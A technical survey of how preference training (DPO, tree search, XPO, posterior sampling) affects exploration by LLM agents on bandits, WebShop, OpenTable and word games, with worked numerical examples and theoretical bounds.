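Training improves models' scores on bandit problems, but not always by making them explore more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on a model's own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the "knowing-doing gap", where a model fails to act on what it knows. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen models until their average regret was comparable to UCB's, even in games six times longer than those in training. They found that much of the gain came from greedier play, and that the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to abandon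 the best button early and for good. Some models rewarded for copying UCB beat it on average because they gave up sooner on buttons that started badly.

Collecting varied training data is a separate problem. Developers usually get variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out that different words can describe the same action. For example, "open the first result" and "click result one" lead to the same page. In their bandit tests, Llama-3.1 8B pressed the best button only 10% to 13% of the time at temperatures up to 1. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increased this to 68%, but sampling at high temperatures also produced more invalid commands. Their own method, which asks the model to list different actions and then samples from the list, reached 70%, compared with 82% for UCB, a standard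 bandit algorithm. Each figure for the language model comes from only 20 runs.

None of these bandit tests includes the strongest systems of late 2026, but the models tested are similar in size to many browsing agents trained on trajectory preferences.

### Agent Q and the first page of results

Putta and colleagues started with xLAM, an open model already trained on WebShop demonstrations. They used 11,000 shopping tasks for training and 1,087 for testing. The starting model made a perfect purchase in 28.6% of the test tasks. RFT, which copies the agent's own successes, raised this to 31.3%. Trajectory-level DPO, which trains the agent to prefer successful attempts to failed ones, raised it to 40.6% according to the paper's text, but to 37.5% according to a figure caption. The text also reports a 9.3-point gain over RFT, which fits 40.6%. With either number, learning from failures as well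 as successes helped, but the agent remained below the average human score of 50.0%.

WebShop returns several pages of products for each query, with buttons for moving between them. Putta and colleagues found that the agent nearly always picked the best match from the first page, which they describe as "a weak exploration strategy". DPO had apparently made the agent better at choosing and buying from the products it was shown.

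The preference pairs may have taught the agent little about looking past the first page of results. If both attempts in a pair stayed on the first page, and one bought the right shoe while the other bought the wrong colour, the agent learns from that pair to check the colour. If the right product was on page three and the agent never went there, the task produced no pair.

### How the tree search works

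To address this, they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, which makes the agent try alternatives at the same point in a task. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the agent's history, and each branch is an action. The search builds the tree by repeating a cycle.

At a new page, the agent proposes several actions. A critic, which is the same base model with a different prompt, picks the action that looks most useful for the task, then picks again from the rest until it has ranked them all. The ranking gives the search some guidance before any outcomes are available.

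The search next chooses an action with the UCB1 rule. It starts from the first page and, at each page $h$, takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h,a)}}.$$

$Q(h,a)$ is the average result of earlier attempts that took this action on this page. $N(h)$ counts visits to the page, $N(h,a)$ counts the times the search took the action there, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited a results page ten times. It opened the first product nine times and succeeded in three, which gives a score of $0.33+0.48=0.81$. It went to the next page once and failed, which gives $0+1.07=1.07$. Going to the next page has the higher score, so the search tries it again despite the earlier failure.

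When the search reaches a page that it has not yet explored, the agent carries on in its ordinary way until the attempt ends. This is called a rollout, and it earns $R=1$ for success or 0 for failure. The search then goes back along the route and updates the average for every action on it:

$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow\frac{Q(h,a)\,N(h,a)+R}{N(h,a)+1},\qquad N(h,a)\leftarrow N(h,a)+1.$$

If the second visit to the next page ends in a correct purchase, the average for turning the page rises from 0 to 0.5, above the 0.33 for opening the first product.

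The finished tree supplies pairs for step-level DPO, which compares two actions taken from the same page. Putta and colleagues score each action with a weighted average of its $Q$ value and a value based on the critic's ranking. They keep a pair if the two actions' scores differ by more than a threshold. In the example, turning the page could now be preferred directly over opening the first product, a comparison that the trajectory pairs may have lacked.

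This design also reduces the effect of luck, a problem in trajectory-level DPO, because a value averaged over several rollouts depends less on whether one item happened to be in stock. Putta and colleagues prove that step-level DPO finds the best policy under the KL penalty if the preferences follow that policy's own action values, with either action often preferred when their values are close. Their actual pairs come from a limited number of rollouts by the current agent, a critic's assessments and a fixed threshold, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the result in practice.

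### What the search added

On WebShop, step-level training improved on trajectory-level DPO by only 0.9 points. Tree search at test time helped far more, raising the starting model from 28.6% to 48.4% without further training. The fully trained agent with search reached 50.5%, just above the human average.

The tree search therefore found good purchases, but training on its results taught the agent little more about finding them in a single attempt. Putta and colleagues attribute the small gain to the length of WebShop tasks, which average 6.8 steps. They consider this short enough for the agent to learn from the final outcome alone. This explanation concerns credit assignment and doesn't account for the agent's failure to turn pages. They do not report how often the agent turned the page after step-level training, so it is unclear whether that training changed this behavior.

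The test-time figures also call for caution because tree search uses many rollouts where an ordinary attempt uses one. As described, the procedure also updates its values from real outcomes. If it did so during testing, the agent could learn whether a purchase was right before committing to it, which a shopper cannot do.

The team saw larger training gains on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site where tasks take 13.9 steps on average. The agent had to find the restaurant, set the date, time and party size, enter the customer's details and complete the reservation. GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether the agent had succeeded. xLAM failed every task on this site, so they switched to Llama 3 70B.

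| Agent | Success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 18.6% | |
| RFT | 67.2% | copies 600 of its own successes |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 71.8% | also learns from failures |
| Step-level DPO, outcomes only | 75.2% | compares actions found by tree search |
| Agent Q | 81.7% | adds the critic's rankings |
| Agent Q with search at test time | 95.4% | searches before it commits |

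Most of the improvement came from RFT, which imitates successful trajectories without comparing them to failed ones. A single round added 48.6 points and took the agent past GPT-4o, which scored 62.6% without training on the task. Much of this gain probably came from learning how the site and the command format work. Trajectory-level DPO, which started from the RFT agent, then added 4.6 points.

The next gain, 3.4 points, is the table's closest measure of exploration during training, since both methods learn only from success and failure. But tree search tried more varied actions, and the loss also changed to compare single actions instead of whole attempts, so the gain could come from better data, better credit assignment, or both.

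Adding the critic raised the result by another 6.5 points, to 81.7%. The critic is a frozen copy of the base model, so the agent did not learn from a stronger teacher. But it did learn from the critic's judgments of individual actions, so its training was no longer outcome-only.

Search at test time added 13.7 points. It also raised the RFT agent, which had no preference training, from 67.2% to 84.3%, slightly above the full Agent Q in a single attempt. Preference training still helped when the agent searched, raising the result from 84.3% to 95.4%. In 2021, by contrast, WebGPT's developers found that reinforcement learning added little when they selected the best of many attempts.

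OpenTable tests exploration only in part. The agent may have to find another city or settle for the closest available time, but the route is otherwise much the same for every booking, so an agent can improve a lot by learning it well. Searching is also riskier on a live site than in a simulation. The search has to return to earlier pages and try something else, and Putta and colleagues warn that an agent may not be able to undo a payment or an email.

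### PAPRIKA: games that hide the answer

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* gives stronger evidence that preferences between trajectories can teach in-task exploration. Its method, PAPRIKA, also uses trajectory-level DPO, but on tasks that an agent can rarely complete without first gathering information. There are ten groups of them:

- twenty questions, and a similar game about guessing a city;
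- Wordle, and Mastermind with a four-digit code;
- Battleship and Minesweeper;
- a murder mystery, and a customer-service call about a faulty product;
- working out the hidden rule that changes a row of ones and zeros;
- a bandit in which the agent has 20 presses and must then name the best button.

Programs run the games with fixed rules. In the four conversational games, GPT-4o-mini plays the other side and also checks claimed wins. This setup sometimes failed. In one city game, GPT-4o-mini rejected a wrong guess and then told the agent the answer. A manual check of 200 recorded wins in these games found three such cases.

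Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, attempted each task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, which was very hard for it. The researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to vary the attempts and used Min-p sampling to keep the text coherent. Min-p excludes any word fragment whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely fragment's probability. They set this fraction to 0.3, so if the most likely fragment has a probability of 50%, the model can't choose any fragment below 15%.

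For each task, the preferred trajectory was the successful one with the fewest turns. The researchers picked the rejected trajectory at random from those that failed or took many more turns, because this gave more varied data and better results than always picking the worst. They used only one pair per task because they noticed that using several made DPO more likely to lower the probability of the preferred trajectories too. They first trained the model on 17,181 successful trajectories with supervised learning, then on 5,260 pairs with DPO, adding a supervised term for the preferred trajectory to the DPO loss.

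Averaged over the ten groups, the success rate rose by 47% of its original value, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 59%. The trained model also needed fewer turns. In one game of twenty questions where the answer was an orca, the original model established that the animal was a mammal that lives in water, but then asked whether it was a human. The trained model asked whether the animal was a mammal, lived on land and lived in saltwater, and had the answer by its ninth question.

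Adding the preference stage gave better results than supervised training alone on the four groups where the researchers tested it. When they instead trained the original model on 100,000 ordinary conversations, it got worse at the games, so practice at long conversations does not explain the overall gain.

In the transfer tests, the researchers trained the model on nine groups of games and tested it on a tenth. When they left out the bandit games, the model's success at naming the best button still rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. It also improved on the other held-out groups they report, though only minimally on Mastermind.

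Some of the bandit gain may come from learning to format replies rather than learning to explore. In games run by a program, a badly formatted reply counts as a loss, and several of the nine training games use the same reply format as the bandit. On the standard bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, PAPRIKA reduced regret when there were few buttons, but the advantage disappeared as the number of buttons grew. The model had learned something that transfers, but it had not become a good explorer in general.

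Preferring the attempt with the fewest turns could teach an agent to stop gathering information too early, just as WebThinker's preference for fewer tool calls could teach an agent to stop at the first page it reads. The risk is smaller in twenty questions, where an agent that asks too little usually fails. But the rule can also reward lucky guesses. If an agent makes one wild guess per attempt and each has a 5% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will guess correctly, and the quickest success may well be one of these guesses. Since the trained model did better on new secrets, lucky guesses can't have dominated the data.

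Minesweeper involves another form of luck because the game places its mines only after the first move. A preferred and a rejected attempt may therefore have been played on different boards. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* acknowledges that DPO is technically the wrong method in this case, but reports no significant effect on performance.

### Keeping several good routes alive

Even if the training data contain several good ways to do a task, a model trained with DPO may keep only one. DPO raises the probability of successes relative to failures, but has no target for how to divide probability among the successes. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes both the preference pairs and the loss to prevent this.

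Their data collection starts from a successful attempt by an expert model with 122 billion parameters. The procedure restores up to five intermediate points in the attempt and has the expert propose up to three different actions at each. The expert then continues from each action until the attempt ends, and the action is labelled as leading to success or failure. This allows comparisons between actions taken from the same situation. Agent Q's tree search gives similar comparisons, but the agent being trained proposes the actions.

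For a successful action paired with a failed one, the loss is the same as in DPO. For two successful actions, it sets a target for their relative odds. Let $q_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)$ be the reference policy's probability for successful action $j$, rescaled so that the successful actions add up to one. The target is

$$q(j)=\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{k}q_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

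With $\alpha=1$, the target keeps the reference policy's odds, and with $\alpha=0$ it treats all successful actions equally. Suppose two actions both succeed and the reference policy favours one by 9 to 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ the target odds are 3 to 1, so the less common action should rise from 10% to 25% of the total. To train towards this, the method converts the target into a probability for each pair and replaces DPO's all-or-nothing label with it:

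$$p^*=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{q(u)}{q(v)}-\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(u)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}\right]\right).$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two successful actions. The loss is smallest when the policy has moved their odds from the reference value to exactly the target value.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop and two grid games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI. They counted how many different successful routes the agent found in 20 attempts at the same task. On WebShop, two routes count as the same if they differ only in query wording. DPO and Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) start from the same imitation-trained model and learn from the same sets of actions.

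| | WebShop success | WebShop routes | Average success, three benchmarks | Average routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 26% | 3.4 | 66% | 7.2 |
| DPO | 26% | 2.4 | 68% | 6.2 |
| DDO | 36% | 4.4 | 76% | 8.0 |

DPO reduced the number of different successful routes the agent found. On average, so did the four other preference methods in the comparison, including two that try to preserve variety by choosing the pairs differently. DDO increased the number, partly because the agent succeeded more often and only successful attempts can add routes. Relative to its number of successes, the DDO agent was about as varied as the imitation agent, so DDO seems to preserve variety more than it creates it.

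With its temperature raised to 1.5, the DPO agent averaged 7.8 routes, close to DDO's 8.0, but its success rate was still nine points lower than DDO's. Variety also helped the agent recover from mistakes. When Ko and colleagues replaced one action in a successful BabyAI attempt, the DDO agent recovered 75.2% of the time and the DPO agent 69.7%.

One WebShop example is close to Agent Q's problem. The DDO agent bought the same item by two routes. In one, it inspected a product and then refined its search, and in the other it turned to another page of results before refining. This agent had therefore not stopped turning pages entirely. But this is a single example, and the other WebShop results also come from small samples. The success rates are based on 50 shopping tasks, so the gain from 26% to 36% is five tasks, and the route counts are based on only three tasks.

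The number of routes also measures variety between attempts, not in-task exploration.

### Why do the results differ?

The loss can't explain much of the difference between the results of PAPRIKA and Agent Q's first experiment. Both used trajectory-level DPO, although PAPRIKA added a supervised term. The models and tasks also differed, and I expect the tasks mattered most.

In twenty questions, an agent that gathers no information almost always loses, so nearly every preferred trajectory contains some useful exploration. In WebShop, an agent can succeed without leaving the first page of results whenever a suitable product is there. Going to later pages helps only in the remaining tasks, and those tasks produce no preference pairs if the agent never leaves the first page.

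Another possible explanation is more varied data. PAPRIKA chose the best of 20 deliberately varied attempts, so unusual behaviour had many chances to appear and be chosen. But Agent Q's tree search also produced varied actions, and training on them added only 0.9 points on WebShop. Variety may help only if it includes the right kind of action. If the agent rarely proposes turning the page, even a search that favours untried actions will rarely test it.

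Ko and colleagues ran the only experiments here that vary the data and the loss separately. They trained with DPO and DDO on two kinds of comparison, one between separately sampled attempts and one between alternative actions at a restored point.

| | BabyAI success | BabyAI routes | BabaIsAI success | BabaIsAI routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, separate attempts | 76% | 8.8 | 78% | 6.0 |
| DPO, restored points | 84% | 8.6 | 94% | 7.6 |
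| DDO, separate attempts | 87% | 9.2 | 83% | 7.0 |
| DDO, restored points | 92% | 10.4 | 99% | 9.4 |

Better data raised success by 5 to 16 points with either loss. With DPO, better data did not reliably preserve more routes; the number fell slightly on BabyAI. Changing the loss increased both success and the number of routes in every comparison. A developer who wants an agent to keep several good strategies therefore has reason to change the loss as well as the data, at least in small grid games where, unlike on most live websites, a program can restore any earlier position.

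These experiments also measure different things. Putta and colleagues noticed the first-page habit by watching what the agent did, while PAPRIKA's evidence is mostly success rates and numbers of turns. The bandit results from Chen and colleagues show that an agent can improve its average score while exploring less. A more direct test, which none of these papers includes, would be to move the right product to the second page in half of WebShop's training tasks, train an agent with ordinary trajectory-level DPO, and count how often it turns the page on new tasks.

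## What can be learned about searches the agent rarely tries?

Preference training can make a rare action common, but only if some of the training attempts include it. An agent that almost never opens the second page of results produces almost no evidence about what is there. Several algorithms seek out untried actions, and there are proofs that this can greatly reduce the data needed, but none of the experiments reported with these algorithms used a browsing agent.

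### An example with two pages of results

In an example with invented numbers, the answer to a question is on the first page of search results 60% of the time and on the second page otherwise. After reading the first page, the agent can't tell whether it has found the right answer. If it stops there, it succeeds exactly when the answer is on page one. If it continues to page two, it succeeds 90% of the time, whichever page the answer is on.

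Suppose the agent continues 5% of the time and stops otherwise, and that continuing succeeds 40% of the time and stopping 10%. A developer collects two attempts at each of 1,938 tasks, the number of WebShop tasks that ETO used. A pair helps the agent learn this choice only if one attempt stopped, the other continued, and just one succeeded. The attempts make different choices in $2\times0.05\times0.95=9.5\%$ of pairs. In 36% of those pairs only the continuing attempt succeeds ($0.4\times0.9$), and in 6% only the stopping attempt does ($0.6\times0.1$). That leaves about 77 useful pairs, and the continuing attempt succeeds in six out of seven of them.

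| How often the agent continues | Useful pairs | Best policy under the KL penalty | DPO, if continuing wins 6 in 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 51% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 4% | over 99.9% |
| Never | 0 | 0% | no evidence |

The last two columns, with $\beta=0.1$, are easiest to compare in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an action with probability $p$. The best policy under the KL penalty shifts the log-odds of continuing by the difference in average reward divided by $\beta$, which is $(0.9-0.6)/0.1=3$. DPO infers the reward gap from the win rate, as in the flash-sale example. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds of 6 to 1 imply a gap of $\log 6\approx1.8$, six times the true gap of 0.3. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a shift of about 18.

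Part of the excess comes from leaving ties out of DPO training, which removes the 58% of mixed pairs in which the choice made no difference. If the developer kept these pairs and labelled them by coin flip, the shift would fall to about 6. If the other labels were also noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with the scores as rewards, the shift would be 2.8, close to the correct 3.

The overshoot happens to be useful here because always continuing is the most accurate strategy, but it is less useful with only three pairs. There is a 63% chance that continuing wins all three, in which case no finite shift minimises the DPO loss, so the policy moves further the longer training runs. There is also a 6% chance that continuing loses at least two, which would push the agent away from the better choice.

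*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this weakness of DPO, which can end up always choosing the same action. It contrasts DPO with identity policy optimisation (IPO), whose squared loss pulls each pair towards a fixed gap in log-odds, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$. IPO would shift the log-odds by 5 after three wins out of three, and by 3.6 if continuing won six out of seven.

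Neither DPO nor the ideal policy helps if the agent never continues. A shift of 3 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20, which leaves odds of zero unchanged. Language models rarely give a sensible action a probability of exactly zero, but an action with a tiny probability will also be missing from the data.

Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, an agent that starts at 0.2% reaches only 4%, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. One remedy is a smaller $\beta$. Another is to update the reference policy each round, as ETO does, which would take this agent to 4%, then 45%, then 94%. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments with a mathematics agent, three rounds of training raised average accuracy by 5.8 points when the reference policy was updated, but by only 2.2 points when it was fixed. However, updating the reference policy may also have contributed to ETO's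 decline in later rounds.

### How rare is too rare?

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much an output's starting probability matters in reinforcement learning. In their deliberately trivial task, a model earned a reward only if its output contained the exact words of one particular film quotation.

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
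|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These are different models, so the starting probability may not explain all the differences. But the team also tried fine-tuning each model on the quotation first. Qwen2-1.5B then started at 8% and reached 92.5%, and Qwen3-8B started at 43% and reached 100%. The models could learn the quotation once they produced it often enough to earn rewards.

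There is no universal threshold for the starting success rate, though. On a competition mathematics problem, another model began with a 3.9% success rate, slightly above Qwen2-7B's start on the quotation, and training with a right-or-wrong reward raised that only to 10.2%. Partial credit for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. This is one problem with a hand-built scoring scheme, but it shows that the model could learn to solve the problem, and that the obstacle was finding rewarded attempts. An outcome-only reward gives no partial credit for a promising search that ends in a wrong answer.

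*The Coverage Principle* (2025) measures coverage by the probability that a pre-trained model gives to high-quality responses, and argues that this coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-n to succeed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites supporting experiments that varied the mix of pre-training data, in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified patterns already learned in pre-training. Even a few demonstrations of opening page two could therefore matter for a browsing agent. If they raised the rate at which it opens page two from 0.2% to 5%, the number of useful pairs would increase 24-fold.

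### Learning from a fixed set of attempts

DPO in its basic form learns from comparisons that somebody collected earlier. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved how much such a data set has to contain. They assume that the reference policy generated the data, and require a constant $C$ such that for every policy $\pi$ and every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$,

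$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

In the two-page example, a policy that always continues has a ratio of 20 if the reference policy continues 5% of the time, 500 if it continues 0.2% of the time, and infinity if it never does. The guaranteed limit on DPO's shortfall grows in proportion to $C$. If no finite $C$ exists, there is no guarantee, even if DPO fits the data almost perfectly.

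The proof uses three possible responses, but the reference policy only ever produces two of them. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both by 0.01. With $\beta=0.1$, each then gets about 10% less probability than it should. The probabilities must still add up to one, so the missing 10% goes to the third response, which the data contain nothing about. This could make a browsing agent start turning pages without ever having seen the result, but it could just as easily make the agent start doing something useless.

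Training can sometimes raise the probability of sensible responses that are missing from the data, because the model generalises. Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example in which one response lies halfway between two others in the features the model uses. If the halfway response beats one extreme in the data, a linear model will rate the other extreme, which the data don't contain, higher still. An agent might similarly learn from scrolling further down a page that looking further is useful. Whether a real model makes that connection has to be tested.

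### Learning from fresh attempts

Online training keeps collecting attempts from the policy as it changes. Song, Swamy and colleagues show that online reinforcement learning needs weaker data coverage than DPO. The data only has to cover policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy. Fresh samples make this possible because they let the KL penalty apply to the policy's current behaviour, including behaviour missing from the original data.

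They also built a hybrid called HyPO, which runs DPO on the fixed comparisons and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to calculate the KL penalty. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, HyPO raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries from 44.4% to 50.5%, and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49.

Those fresh samples stop the policy from drifting undetected, but they add no information about which responses are good. In this analysis, even the reinforcement learning relies on a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. A browsing agent with an automatic answer check does get new information, because the check scores every new attempt. If the agent continues 5% of the time, the first round makes continuing more common, the next round contains more mixed pairs, and the behavior soon becomes common.

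However, this process can't start until the agent continues in at least one attempt. If it continues once in 100,000 attempts, a round of 1,938 tasks yields an average of 0.016 useful pairs, so the developer would wait about 60 rounds for the first one.

Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, and proved that it can be disastrously slow. Their problem has only two actions, with a reference policy that rarely takes the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a substantial chance that online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least

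$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds, with one comparison per round. That is 6 rounds for $\beta=0.05$ but 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. Deliberately trying both actions a few times would have settled the question. The result matters because a small $\beta$ is exactly what an agent needs in order to move far from its old habits.

### How XPO explores on purpose

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) is the remedy that Xie and colleagues propose. In each round, the current policy makes one attempt $\tau_i$ at a task $u_i$ and the reference policy makes another, $\tilde\tau_i$. XPO then minimises the usual DPO loss plus one new term:

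$$\min_\pi\;\;\underbrace{\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde\tau_i\mid u_i)}_{\text{new term}}\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^+\mid u_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i^+\mid u_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_i^-\mid u_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_i^-\mid u_i)}\right).$$

Here $\tau_i^+$ and $\tau_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected attempts in the pair, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. The new term makes the reference policy's typical attempts less likely and all others more likely. The DPO term counteracts this only where comparisons show that the typical attempts are better.

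In the two-page example, the reference policy nearly always stops. As long as the data contain no mixed pairs, the DPO term does not oppose continuing, so the new term moves the policy towards it. The next round then provides the missing comparison between attempts that continue and reference attempts that stop. If the policy moved all the way to continuing, 1,938 tasks would yield about 810 useful pairs instead of three. The DPO term would then keep the new behaviour if it won and remove it if it lost.

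This follows an old principle in reinforcement learning called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to act as if untested options were as good as the evidence allows. Either the optimism is right and the agent earns a high reward, or it is wrong and the agent learns something. To see why lowering a probability amounts to optimism, recall that in a deterministic environment the best policy satisfies

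$$V(u)=R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid u)},$$

where $V(u)$ is the value the agent can achieve on the task. Suppose a typical reference attempt earns 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A policy that leaves its probability unchanged implies that the task is worth 0.6. A policy that cuts its probability to a tenth implies a value of 0.83, so there must be something better to find. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours those that imply a higher value.

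The guarantee depends on a quantity called coverability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_\mu\;\max_{\pi,\tau}\;\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

The maximum runs over trajectories $\tau$ and the policies the model can represent, and $\mu$ is the best data distribution that anyone could choose. Coverage, by contrast, depends on the data that the reference policy happens to produce. With only two choices, stop or continue, the best $\mu$ splits evenly and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is 2, however rarely the reference policy continues. Leaving out constants and logarithms of $T$, Xie and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds XPO's best policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

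$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many comparisons, but the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$ has gone.

Real browsing has many more than two choices. The new term lowers the probability of the usual attempts but doesn't determine which other actions become more likely, so an agent may have to try the help page, pointless queries and broken commands before it settles on page two. With ten possible actions at each of nine steps, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ could reach a billion in the worst case. It may be far smaller in practice because many routes are similar, but none of these papers estimates it for a browser.

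The guarantee also requires a deterministic environment, because the equation for $V(u)$ otherwise fails for individual trajectories. A frozen search index formally meets this requirement, but the theory then assumes that the model can represent the best policy for every question, and that policy would have to encode in advance which answers are on page two of the search results. The proof also assumes that training finds the minimum of the XPO objective, which Xie and colleagues expect to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

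In their own small test, they ran three rounds of training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared XPO with the same procedure without the new term. XPO scored 29.4 against 27.3 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 against 24.9 on another, Arena-Hard. They caution that different random seeds can change such scores by three or four points, so the gains could be noise. A later method, from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), combines optimistic exploration with cautious use of what the model has already learned. It consistently beat its baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute.

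### Posterior sampling

An agent can also explore by varying its behaviour more when it is more uncertain. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and over the ways the environment might respond. In each round, the algorithm draws two samples from this distribution, each containing a reward function and a model of the environment. It works out the best policy for each sample and runs both policies. A person or a program then picks the better trajectory, and the algorithm updates the distribution.

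Suppose such an agent knows that stopping succeeds 60% of the time but considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for continuing. Continuing is better in 40% of its guesses, so 48% of its pairs compare the two choices, versus 0.4% for the agent that continues 0.2% of the time out of habit. Once the comparisons show that continuing usually works, nearly every guess favours it and the experimenting stops automatically.

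Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, extend this idea to a developer who already has a set of comparisons. Their algorithm, PSPL, uses the old comparisons to form its initial beliefs and takes into account how reliable the person who made them was. It then explores purely to find the best final policy, without regard to how well it performs along the way. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ rounds, the expected shortfall of the final policy is at most of the order of

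$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2AH^3}{K}},$$

leaving out logarithms, and it shrinks further with more and better old comparisons.

Unlike XPO, PSPL doesn't need a deterministic environment, because it learns how the environment behaves. But learning this also makes it hard to use on the web. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and for a browsing agent each history of pages is a separate state. The algorithm also has to compute the best policy for each guess, which is feasible for a small grid but not for the internet.

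Agnihotri and colleagues therefore tested an approximation that randomly leaves out some past comparisons, adds noise to the initial beliefs, refits the model, and treats the result as a guess. It outperformed earlier preference-based methods on RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small control problems where agents do poorly if they settle on a strategy too early. It also produced higher-scoring pictures than dueling posterior sampling in an image-generation test, where the trajectory was the series of steps that turns noise into a picture.

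Xiong and colleagues analysed a related scheme for agents that use tools. One policy follows the best current estimate, while another explores where the data leave the most uncertainty about the rewards and the environment's responses. They prove that this also works in random environments, under standard conditions. In their experiments, though, they replaced the exploring policy with a much simpler method, taking 20 of the 30 attempts at each problem from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. Older versions add some variety, but mixing them won't help if neither version ever opens page two.

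### What a single final score allows

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that an agent that sees only one score per attempt can explore efficiently if coverability is small, but that in some problems having only a single score makes learning exponentially harder.

The algorithm estimates the reward for each step and the long-term value of each action together. Among the estimates that fit the observed scores, it favours those that predict the highest total reward, and acts on them. To collect data, it runs one attempt for each step, following the new policy up to that step and a fixed default policy afterwards. A nine-step search would produce nine attempts per round, each switching policies at a different point.

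To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs at most about

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $d$ measures the complexity of the functions it has to learn. $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ here concerns single steps instead of whole trajectories, which can make it much smaller. Twice as many steps require eight times as many attempts, which is expensive but not hopeless. The bound is only about a factor of $H$ worse than the corresponding one for an agent that sees a reward at every step. Chen and colleagues obtain a similar bound when the agent receives only preferences between two trajectories, and a simpler algorithm when the environment is deterministic.

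The first negative result, from Chen and colleagues, is a constructed case in which a natural shortcut never succeeds, however much data the agent collects. The shortcut is to fit a reward model to the scores and then explore optimistically with that model. In this case, the fitted model's error keeps sending the agent to places where it learns nothing that would correct the error.

The other negative result concerns a problem with only two steps, in which the agent already knows how the environment works. With a reward after each step, the agent needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, but with only the total reward, the number grows exponentially with $d$. The total behaves like a reward that is zero unless the agent picks almost exactly the right direction, and in a space with many dimensions nearly every direction is wrong. A simple analogy is a game in which the first step gives some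 points and the second usually takes them away. The points from each step are informative, but the total is almost always zero.

The positive and negative results are compatible because the hard problem has a huge number of distinct actions, and so does not have small coverability. Choosing between stopping and continuing is different because it involves only two actions. Writing a search query might resemble the hard problem if only one specific phrase out of millions brings up the right document and every other phrase earns zero reward. In most searches, a nearly right query brings up something related, but an outcome-only reward gives no credit for it unless the agent goes on to find the answer.

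### Which methods have reached the browser?

The algorithms with the strongest guarantees have had the least contact with real web pages.

| Method | How it explores | Where its inventors tested it |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Makes the reference policy's usual attempts less likely | Chat and academic benchmarks |
| PSPL | Acts on random guesses drawn from its beliefs | Two control problems, image generation |
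| Method of Xiong and colleagues | Mixes attempts from two versions of the model | Mathematics with a Python interpreter |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | Acts on the most optimistic estimates that fit the scores | Theory only |

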